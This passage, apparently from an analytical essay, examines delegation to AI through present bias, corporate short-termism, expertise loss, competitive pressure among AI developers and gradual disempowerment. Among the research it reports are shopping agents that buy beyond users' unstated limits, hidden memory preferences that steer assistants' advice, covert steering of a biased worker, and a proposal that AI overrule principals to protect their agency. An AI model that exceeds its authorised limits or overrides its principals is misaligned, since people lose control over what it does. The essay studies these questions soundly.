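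Yet she was also right in January, and if she had kept her resolution, she would still be choosing better than the assistant. Delegating in June can be reasonable even if the steps that led there were not. Whether she delegates more than she endorses depends on which of the two judgments is used as the standard, and neither is neutral. In January she had never worked with the assistant, so she was also judging from limited experience.

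The change would have been easier to judge if she had written down in January, before she was tired of applications, what would persuade her to hand over the hiring. For instance, she could have required that 20 writers chosen by the assistant do as well as 20 she chose over the same months. This test would also have kept her in practice, because she would have had to keep making some of the decisions herself.

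## Short horizons in firms that replace human judgment with AI

In a firm, the person who hands a decision to an AI has often changed jobs by the time the bad consequences appear, so other people have to deal with them. A firm can therefore act against its own long-term interest even if nobody in it has present bias or a weak will. Economists call it short-termism when a firm chooses near-term results over greater long-term value.

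Suppose an insurance company replaces its experienced claims assessors with AI. This saves it $10 million in the first year. In each of the next five years it loses a net $4 million, because the AI mishandles unusual claims and the assessors who would have caught its mistakes are gone. The company discounts the future by 10% a year, so the saving is worth 10/1.1 = $9.1 million today, while the later losses come to $13.8 million.

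| Years that count | Value of replacing the assessors ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +9.1 |
| 1–2 | +5.8 |
| 1–3 | +2.8 |
| 1–4 | +0.05 |
| 1–5 | −2.4 |
| 1–6 | −4.7 |

A manager whose bonus depends on the first two years gains from replacing the assessors with AI, even though she has no present bias (β = 1) and discounts the future at the same 10% rate as the company. She would keep the assessors only if at least five years counted toward her bonus.

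The company would be right to replace them if the later losses were below about $2.6 million a year. We would have to know those losses to call the manager short-sighted, and they are the hardest part to predict.

### How share prices can shorten a manager's horizon

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that even perfectly rational investors may cause managers to destroy long-term value, although the investors lose money when this happens.

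In his model, a firm's earnings depend partly on its lasting strength and partly on luck. Investors see only the total, so higher earnings this year lead them to expect higher earnings later. The manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up more next year, for instance by skipping a good investment that investors can't see. She also plans to sell some of her shares soon, so she cares about today's price. She keeps borrowing from the future until the last extra dollar of earnings this year costs the firm this much next year:

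(1 + r) × (1 + q × w/r) / (1 − q)

Here r is the discount rate, q is the fraction of her shares she will sell, and w is how much an extra dollar of earnings raises investors' forecast for each later year. Suppose r and q are both 10% and w is 0.2. She then gives up as much as 1.1 × 1.2/0.9 = $1.47 next year to report one more dollar now. If she sold no shares, she would give up at most $1.10, which is best for the firm. In effect, she turns down investments that return less than 47%, when she should accept anything above 10%.

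Investors expect the manager to borrow from future earnings and deduct the borrowed amount when they value the firm, so she doesn't fool them. But she can't stop on her own, because investors would still make the deduction and undervalue the firm. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't expect them to.

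Managers cut investments first where investors are least likely to notice. A new factory appears in the accounts, but extra staff time spent on keeping clients happy looks like an ordinary expense. Similarly, investors can see the salaries the insurer saves by replacing its assessors with AI, but not the assessors' expertise. Stein's model also implies that start-ups face less pressure to make such cuts, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future.

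A firm can invest for the long term even when its investors hold shares only briefly. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that the share price can rise long before a long-term investment pays off, so even someone who sells next month can gain from it. The price rises early only if investors recognise the investment when the firm makes it.

Stein argued against Michael Jensen, who saw pressure from the stock market as useful discipline for managers who spend shareholders' money on their own preferences. Jensen's view applies to AI too. A manager may keep a large department of assessors because she likes running one, and pressure to raise earnings may push her to hand their work to AI, a decision the company's owners would endorse.

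### Whether firms really sacrifice the long term

Many managers admit to behaving this way. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at publicly traded American companies. Of these, 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value.

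The survey also described a project that would return 16% at a firm whose capital costs 12%. On average, executives put the probability of taking it at 80% if the firm would still meet analysts' earnings forecast, and at 59% if the project would make the firm miss the forecast by 10 cents a share. The probability was only 52% when the firm was going to miss by 50 cents anyway, so the target can't explain all of the reluctance.

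Only about 10% of the people Graham and colleagues approached responded, and they described what they would do. Most also thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because they believed the market severely punishes firms that miss a forecast. If they are right about the market, a single executive can't do much better.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private firms invested substantially more, and responded about four times as strongly when their investment opportunities changed.

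Private firms differ from listed ones in other ways, and managers of listed firms might want to avoid the effort of new investments. Asker and colleagues therefore tested a prediction specific to short-termism, and found that the difference in how the two groups responded to new opportunities was larger where share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news. Where prices did not react to earnings at all, listed and private firms responded equally. The comparison still assumes that private firms invest about the right amount, and some of them may invest too much.

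The strongest evidence against the complaint that American companies are too short-term oriented is how well they have done. Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?*, notes that critics have made this complaint for at least 40 years. If they were right, the damage should be visible by now, but corporate profitability has not eroded. In a draft of the same paper, Kaplan also found little long-term evidence in venture capital, private equity and company valuations that fits the critics' predictions.

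High profits show that short-termism hasn't ruined American business, but not what profits would have been without it. Listed firms may pass up some good investments and still do well, so both findings can be true. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a typical firm adopts AI short-sightedly. The risk of short-sighted adoption is greatest for a listed firm with investors who watch earnings closely in a mature industry, and for costs that don't appear in the firm's accounts.

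### The augmentation trap

Lost expertise is a cost of this kind. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose manager decides how much of her work she does with AI. The formula below uses different letters from theirs, because β already stands for present bias here:

output = (1 − u) × S + (a + b × S − c × u) × u

Here u is the share of work done with AI, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill, which equals her output without AI. The letter a stands for what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and b for how much its contribution depends on the user's judgment. The letter c represents the declining benefit of delegating each further task, since people delegate the easiest tasks first.

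As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, practice builds skill and delegation erodes it. If a worker uses AI for a constant share u of her work, her skill eventually settles at 1 − u times its maximum, so using AI for half of her work leaves her with half of her maximum skill.

Caosun and Aral compare a worker planning a ten-year career with a manager who expects to stay three years. They represent the shorter horizon with a higher discount rate, 33% a year instead of 10%. The first two columns of the table show their results for one set of parameter values (a = 0.8, b = 1.3, c = 1, with a maximum skill of 1) from the first version of the paper (April 2026). The last two columns follow from the formula if usage is constant from the start.

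| Who chooses | Share of work done with AI | Skill in the long run | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worker | 14% | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Manager | 26% | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.94 |

Under the manager's policy, output starts 22% higher than without AI and falls below its old level only after about five years, two years after the manager leaves.

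The worker would also reasonably choose to use AI and accept slightly lower output later, because the early gains are worth more to her. Caosun and Aral call this an augmentation trap only if her career as a whole goes worse than it would have without AI. In this example it doesn't if she discounts the future at 10%, but at 5% the later losses would weigh enough that the manager's policy would put her in the trap.

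She is also more likely to be in the trap if she values her skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as finding another job. In this model, a worker who chooses for herself whether to use the AI can't fall into the trap, because she could have decided not to use it. That result assumes she has no present bias.

Many uses of AI don't lead to the trap. Caosun and Aral suggest that firms can automate data entry and routine letters without long-run harm, because AI does these tasks well enough alone. Experienced doctors who use AI for diagnosis may also gain, because the quality of the result still depends on their judgment. In their example of entry-level financial analysis, output rises at first and later falls below its original level. These examples are only illustrations, since nobody has measured a and b for any of these jobs.

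The model could be too pessimistic because it leaves out the new skills workers may gain by using AI, such as finding errors in its output, and the possibility that the AI will improve. A large enough rise in a would make full automation better than working without AI, even if the worker lost all her skill.

If lost expertise does matter, paying managers differently could help. Caosun and Aral propose tying part of a manager's bonus to how skilled her former staff are some years later, much as some firms delay share awards. They also propose an experiment that would randomly assign managers short-term or multi-year bonuses. If they are right, managers with short-term bonuses would have their staff use AI more than managers with multi-year bonuses would, but only in jobs where using AI harms long-run output.

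### What happens to expertise at work

Evidence from medicine supports part of this mechanism. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of those done in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Other changes at the centres could have caused it, and the comparison doesn't show how well doctors did with AI.

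As AI improves, firms may also have to give up more output each year to keep workers prepared for failures that happen less often. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved in tasks an AI could do alone. This lowers output now but makes the workers better at taking over when the AI fails. Workers learn less when failures are rare, so they have to be more involved to stay equally skilled. If skill builds and fades at the same rate, the required involvement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.83 when the AI fails in one case out of five and 0.95 when it fails in one out of twenty.

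*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes another model in which AI reduces both effort and skill, but productivity falls only where the loss of skill outweighs what the AI adds.

Firms can also lose expertise if they stop training new experts. Catrinescu extends the augmentation trap to a firm with senior and junior staff. AI takes over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn, so the firm eventually runs short of people who can do the remaining tasks. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on assumptions, including how fast AI acquires experts' knowledge, which Catrinescu says is the least certain number in the model. But if the losses come anywhere near this late, they would fall outside the horizon of a manager who looks three years ahead.

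US payroll data fit the first stage of this story. According to research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Catrinescu cites, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower by June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. But the OECD says the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and the European Central Bank attributes most of the problem in the euro area to a weaker economy.

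Even if AI is causing firms to hire fewer juniors, those firms may be planning for the long term. They might expect AI to do senior work too by the time today's juniors would be ready for it. They may also doubt that the juniors they train will stay.

### Firms that replaced staff and changed course

Some firms have regretted replacing people with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people for this work again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It withdrew the cuts the following month and admitted it had misjudged whether it still needed those employees.

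Neither case is clear evidence of short-termism. The bank discovered its mistake within weeks, when the managers responsible were still there to take the blame, and it seems to have misjudged what the bot could do. Klarna's chief executive described giving too much weight to savings, but he was still there to correct the decision. Short-termism would do the most damage where the bad effects take years to appear, and most replacements of people by AI are too recent for such effects to have shown.

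Reversals also attract more attention than replacements that work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) mention in *The AI Layoff Trap* that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI, and that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary. It is too early to tell whether either company will regret its decision.

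The best evidence of a benefit comes from a firm that gave AI to its customer-support workers instead of replacing them. Catrinescu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI raised these workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for the least experienced. The gains are less obvious across firms in general. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But fewer than 40% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

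Many firms seem to be adopting AI before it raises profits, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that managers use it to boost this year's earnings. These firms may be investing for the long term, following fashion or trying to impress investors with their plans.

### Short horizons or competition

Firms may also hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do. Suppose competing insurers can charge less if they replace their assessors. An insurer gains customers worth $6 million if it alone replaces its assessors, and loses the same amount if only its rivals do. The table adds this competitive effect to the full six-year value of the replacement, −$4.7 million.

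| | Rivals keep their assessors | Rivals replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps its assessors | 0 | −6.0 |
| Insurer replaces them | +1.3 | −4.7 |

Each insurer is better off replacing its assessors, whatever its rivals do. When they all do so, they all lose $4.7 million, even though every manager took all six years into account. No insurer can avoid this outcome by deciding alone, as with the students who stayed on TikTok because their friends did.

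The two problems need different remedies. Far-sighted insurers would welcome a binding agreement to keep their assessors. A manager with a two-year horizon would oppose it, because replacing the assessors is worth $5.8 million to her even if it wins no customers. Longer bonus periods would change her decision, but they would not change what the far-sighted insurers decide.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that competition can have this effect across a whole sector. In their model, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which reduces every firm's sales. A firm that automates a task keeps the entire saving but, with ten equal firms, bears only a tenth of the lost sales.

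Suppose a task costs $1 when a person does it and $0.30 when an AI does, and each automated task reduces the sector's sales by $0.35. If each further task is harder to automate, a monopolist might stop at 35% of tasks. Ten competing firms would then each automate 66.5%, and their profits would rise by only about a fifth as much as if they had all stopped at 35%. Short horizons don't cause this result, because the model assumes that every firm foresees exactly what will happen. A short horizon could also lead a monopolist to automate too much, but the model doesn't include that effect.

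The size of this effect depends on how much income displaced workers lose and how much of it they would have spent in the sector. The example assumes that they replace only 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the rest in the sector. If they quickly found equally good jobs, the problem would disappear.

AI developers face a similar choice about their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, by its own models' ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate how fast it advances. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needs managing.

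If these companies mean what they say, competition explains their behaviour better than short horizons do, because a company that would stop if its rivals did has a reason not to stop alone. Amodei called for three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, and Altman promised to match it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

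But a company risks little by calling for coordination if it expects others to refuse. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump rejected restrictions on AI. A company in the lead might also want everyone to slow down so that it can keep its position.

Competition does not always prevent a company from stopping alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, after security incidents involving its agents. In both cases the harm was immediate and public, so even managers with short horizons had reason to act.

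An agreement that outsiders could verify would be a better test. If the developers signed it and kept to it, competition had probably kept them from stopping earlier. If some refused even though all their rivals were willing to stop, short horizons would be one possible reason, but those companies might also believe that automating their research is worth the risk.

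## What a faithful AI can do when its principal's instructions conflict over time

Longer bonus periods and binding agreements change what a principal has reason to do, but a faithful AI has to serve its principal as she is, even when she contradicts herself. For example, on Sunday the manager told her assistant to wait for her review, and on Tuesday she tells it to decide alone.

Two managers could have sent those messages. One is weak-willed. A review still takes her 5 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit, but present bias (β = 0.7) makes her skip it on the day. The other has seen the assistant's error rate fall from one in ten to one in twenty since she made her plan. A review now brings her only 3 units of benefit, so she has sensibly changed her mind.

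### Four policies

The assistant could obey the latest instruction, keep to the standing one, infer from her behaviour what she wants in the long run, or remind her of her plan and ask. The table shows each manager's loss per proposal, measured in long-run utility, which leaves out β. It includes two versions of inferring and two of asking.

| Policy | Loss if she is weak-willed | Loss if she has changed her mind |
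|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest instruction | 1 | 0 |
| Keep to the standing instruction | 0 | 2 |
| Infer, assuming she has no bias | 1 | 0 |
| Infer, assuming β = 0.7 and no new information | 0 | 2 |
| Remind and ask on the day | 1, plus the interruption | The interruption |
| Remind and ask in advance | The interruption | The interruption |

She loses twice as much from a needless review as from a wrongly skipped one. So keeping to her standing instruction is better than obeying her latest one only if the assistant is more than two-thirds sure that she is weak-willed.

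The manager may not know which policy she wants either, because she may both expect to be tempted and be unsure about the future. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people want to commit themselves when they expect to be tempted and to stay flexible when they are unsure about the future.

She may also forget what she told the assistant. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 questions that required the user to make a choice. When the assistants' memory held only neutral facts about the user, they told the user what to choose without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. They did this most often when the researchers had planted a preference in the memory, and users could not see why. A rule that the manager set in January could influence her assistant's answers in the same way long after she has stopped thinking about it.

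Tests of AI models can also favour the standing instruction. Under a scoring guide in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a reply counts as giving way if it supports an immediate preference that conflicts with the user's long-term goal. An assistant that obeyed either manager on Tuesday would be scored as giving way, although it would be right to obey one of them.

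### When to ask

Asking the weak-willed manager on Tuesday morning about that day's reviews doesn't help her, because each is worth −0.8 to her even if she remembers her plan perfectly. If the assistant asks about Wednesday's reviews instead, she keeps them, because each is worth +0.7 to her a day ahead. The manager who has changed her mind drops them, because even with the same present bias she values each at 0.7 × (3 − 5) = −1.4.

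The assistant could use this difference by delaying any change to the review rule until the next day, as with changes to the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. The weak-willed manager would then see no reason to change the rule. The other manager would still change it, after one more day of needless reviews.

A delay does harm when something unusual happens. If a crisis on Tuesday raised the effort of a review to 8 units, the weak-willed manager would be right to skip it, and the delay would leave her 2 units worse off. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but she could then declare an emergency every day. The delay also has to be her own choice, because an assistant that imposed it without her agreement would be overruling her, even if it guessed correctly.

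The wording of the question matters as well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. The manager may therefore answer differently if the assistant reminds her that she wanted help with her self-control than if it tells her that it made one mistake in its last 20 proposals. A fair reminder would mention both. Even that may not help after months of delegation. If she has lost interest in reviewing or forgotten how to do it well, she will give the same answer whether the assistant asks her a week ahead or on the day.

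### Inferring preferences from biased choices

Software that learns from people's choices usually assumes that they choose what they value most, apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start instead from a model of a biased planner and work backwards:

1. They describe many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs and biases. Some discount an outcome d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience, and these people can be naive or sophisticated. Each person chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(α × value), so better options are more likely but not certain.
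2. They calculate how likely each of these people would be to do what the real person did.
3. They use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the people who fit the behaviour well and lower that of the others.

In their main example, someone sets off towards a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A naive planner who slightly prefers the café would do this. A sophisticated one would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

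Evans and colleagues then consider a person who ends up eating doughnuts on two walks and reaches the café by the longer route on a third. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café, give or take 7 percentage points, so both results are close to an even split.

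The same method works for the manager, with β in place of k and α = 1. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to be weak-willed or to have changed her mind. A weak-willed manager skips a review with a probability of 0.69, and one who has changed her mind skips it with a probability of 0.88, so one skipped review lowers the probability that she is weak-willed to 44%, and five lower it to 23%. An assistant that only watches what she does on the day therefore becomes more confident, with each review she skips, that she is happy to delegate.

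Her plans are more informative. If she skips one review and then says on Sunday that she wants to review next week's proposals, the probability that she is weak-willed rises from 44% to 81%, because a manager who no longer values reviews would rarely plan them.

These figures assume that only two explanations are possible, but the same behaviour usually fits more. When Evans and colleagues showed people the walk to the doughnut shop without telling them anything about the walker, some said she had given in to temptation. Others said she didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, or liked this one better. The last two kinds of explanation were more common, and the model also rated them higher. Similarly, the manager may skip a review because she wrongly believes the assistant never makes mistakes.

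More data of the same kind may not help. The title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states the general problem. When the manager skips a review, the simplest explanation is that she doesn't value it, but that is false if she is weak-willed. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that designers have to assume a discount rate or estimate it along with the preferences. It suggests that an AI could act as an adviser and help people correct their inconsistencies, which would leave the decision with them.

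Stated preferences can also be unreliable. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people want help with emails that take a lot of effort to write, not with urgent ones, and that they describe their reasons poorly. It recommends learning preferences from behaviour instead of surveys. But a sensible person and a present-biased one would both ask for help when the work is hard, so an assistant can't tell from this behaviour which of them it is serving.

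### Systems that learn from impulsive use

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a media platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can only see how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the impulsive side carries on to the next one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The thoughtful side gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − q. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average, for a user who visits at all:

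items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. On a platform where p and q are both 0.8, a user views 5 + 4 = 9 items and gains 5 − 4 = 1 unit. On a platform where p is 0 and q is 8/9, she also views 9 items but gains 9 units. Both platforms record the same session length. If the first platform raises p by making its content more moreish, users stay longer until p reaches about 0.83, when a visit stops being worthwhile and they suddenly stop coming.

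Good intentions don't solve this problem, which would also affect a browser add-on that re-ranked content purely for the user's benefit. An assistant would face it too if it learned from how many proposals the manager let through unread. It would do better to learn from what she decides beforehand, such as her Sunday settings, which resemble the thoughtful side's choice in the model of whether to visit the platform at all. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that tempting content can be valuable, and so can tempting delegation.

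### Whether the long-run self should decide

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion likewise favours the manager's plan. But to apply it, an assistant has to know how much of her reluctance is bias. A manager with β = 0.7 for whom a review takes 5 units of effort behaves on the day exactly like an unbiased but tired manager for whom it takes 5/0.7, or about 7.1. Under the criterion, the biased manager should do a review worth 6 units and the tired one should not.

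The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) are more cautious about overruling choices. In their approach, one option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. When she plans ahead, the manager chooses to review, but on the day she chooses not to, so neither option counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel do let an analyst disregard a choice if separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood it. An assistant could therefore set aside Tuesday's instruction if the manager had misread the error record, but not just because it differs from Sunday's.

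Robert Sugden, another economist, objects to correcting preferences at all. He argues that economists who do so imagine a perfectly rational person inside the real one, with true preferences that psychology distorts, and have little reason to think such a person exists. People can regard both their earlier and their later choices as their own, and may value the freedom to choose differently tomorrow. An assistant built on this view would do what the manager says on Tuesday.

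Sugden's objection is strongest when the AI would have to guess what she really wants. It is weaker when she has asked for help keeping to a plan, because that request is also her choice. But she made the request on Sunday, and an assistant that gives it priority on Tuesday still favours one of her choices over another, which is not neutral. However, a delay that she chose and can cancel with a day's notice restricts her much less than a fixed rule would.

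### Making the planned choice easier

An assistant can also change the task instead of overruling anyone. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues study this in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), using a map of tasks that a person works through step by step. At each point he picks the route that seems to take the least effort, counting the next step in full and multiplying the effort of all later steps by β. He gives up if that total exceeds β times the reward.

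In one example, an engineer called Bob has a present bias of β = 1/2, so a reward of 36 feels like 18 to him. His team lead, Alice, wants him to include a thorough evaluation.

| Route | Effort of each step | Perceived cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with little testing | 10, 2, 10 | 16 |
| Simplified route with partial testing | 10, 8, 8 | 18 |
| Thorough route with evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |

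Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice only removes it, he takes the simplified route, which also omits the evaluation. So she also adds a link that lets him switch to the thorough route after his first step, for 1 unit of effort. At that point, the thorough route seems to him to take 1 + 20/2 = 11 units and the simplified one 8 + 8/2 = 12, so he switches and does the evaluation.

The plan works only because Bob doesn't foresee it. He starts because he expects to take the simplified route, but ends up doing 31 units of work instead of 26. That may suit Alice, but an AI that serves Bob would need his agreement before steering him like this. Belova and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of changes that works is computationally hard, even on some very simple maps.

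The manager's assistant could act more openly by summarising each proposal so that a review took 4 units of effort instead of 5. The weak-willed manager would then review on the day, because the review would be worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 to her, more than the effort of 4. The manager who has changed her mind would still skip it, because it is worth only 3 to her. The assistant wouldn't have to refuse an instruction or guess which manager it had. But the summaries have to be good, because if they hid one mistake in ten, a review would be worth only 0.7 × 5.4 = 3.78 on the day, less than the effort of 4, and the weak-willed manager would skip it again.

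An assistant could also hand some decisions back to people to keep them in practice, much as the firm in *Managing the Human Fallback* keeps its workers involved. The same conflict arises here, because practice takes effort now and helps later. A weak-willed manager may approve the arrangement in advance, then return each decision to the assistant when it arrives.

### Explicit limits and an AI's own patience

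A standing instruction helps only if the AI follows it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 language models as shopping agents that could buy a product, ask first or decline. Each shopper had set a maximum price for automatic purchases. With neutral or permissive instructions, the models bought an otherwise suitable product 91–99% of the time, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit. When it cost 120% of the limit, they bought it 0.4% of the time.

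The models were much worse at judging unstated limits. Fifteen people played the shopper and said how far they would let the agent go. When these people would not have allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39–87% of the time. A short written policy, fitted to each person's answers, reduced this to 11–48%. The 15 people often disagreed with each other and weren't spending their own money, so the exact rates mean little. The contrast still suggests that the manager should tell her assistant never to approve a payment above $5,000 without her, instead of asking it to be careful with large payments.

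Each model made a single decision, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would keep to a limit that the shopper later told it to ignore.

When instructions leave room for judgment, an AI's own tendency to favour earlier or later rewards may affect what it does. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models choose between the two. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the person they were choosing for. An assistant like this could push a patient plan on someone who has good reasons to want the money now. Choosing the later reward also doesn't necessarily correct present bias, since the person may have planned all along to take the earlier one.

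### Whether faithful AI would prevent gradual disempowerment

Some people doubt that gradual disempowerment could happen if AI were faithful. They argue that hardly anyone who runs a company or a country wants to lose control of it. If an arrangement would leave these people powerless in ten years, a capable and faithful AI could warn them, and they would choose a different one out of self-interest. On this view, handing over decisions is harmless in itself, because owners who let AI run a company still have power as long as they decide what happens to the profits.

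The argument is convincing for people who would otherwise misjudge the consequences, but they may never ask. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "cognitive friction", meaning that an AI should sometimes question an ambiguous request or ask a person to check it, even when no safety rule forbids the request. Too many such questions could defeat their purpose. For example, the programmers who tested Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of permission requests.

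Principals may also hear the warning and accept the risk. The weak-willed manager already knows that a review is worth 6 units, so telling her again changes nothing. The parents who read that AI had lowered students' test scores were willing to pay almost as much for it as other parents. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, for instance if an owner close to retirement cares more about income than about her successors' influence.

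Competition between people is a harder problem. In the firm with 100 managers, a faithful assistant would correctly tell each manager that she gains by delegating, but once they all delegated, they would all be worse off. Those who trust faithful AI reply that it can compete as hard as any other AI and still leave the final say to people, so keeping control need not put them at a large disadvantage.

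Much depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a company back once or every year. A company that loses 10% of its size once stays 10% smaller than an otherwise equal rival. If it instead shrinks by 1% relative to the rival every year, it is about 39% smaller after 50 years. AI advisers might help rivals agree on limits, but they might also help them evade those limits. And if only the owners of AI companies kept control, most people would still have lost their influence.

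*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that faithfulness is the wrong goal, because an AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions can change those intentions. It proposes that AI systems protect people's long-term ability to act as a separate goal, and that the systems increasingly judge what threatens that ability. Such an AI could stop a principal who had heard a warning and accepted the risk. But people would then be delegating a large decision to the AI, namely which decisions they should keep.

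Jedlička (2026) doubts the gradual scenarios for a different reason. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people usually interpret new technologies, organise and fight over them. He expects serious conflict, perhaps set off by the expectation of powerful AI alone, and thinks trends could reverse or split between countries.

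Some of this is already visible. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts within weeks, and thousands of people have sued social media companies. But the first of those lawsuits to reach trial did so more than 20 years after Facebook launched. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms also includes lock-in, which would make handovers harder to reverse. Opposition has to come while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers.
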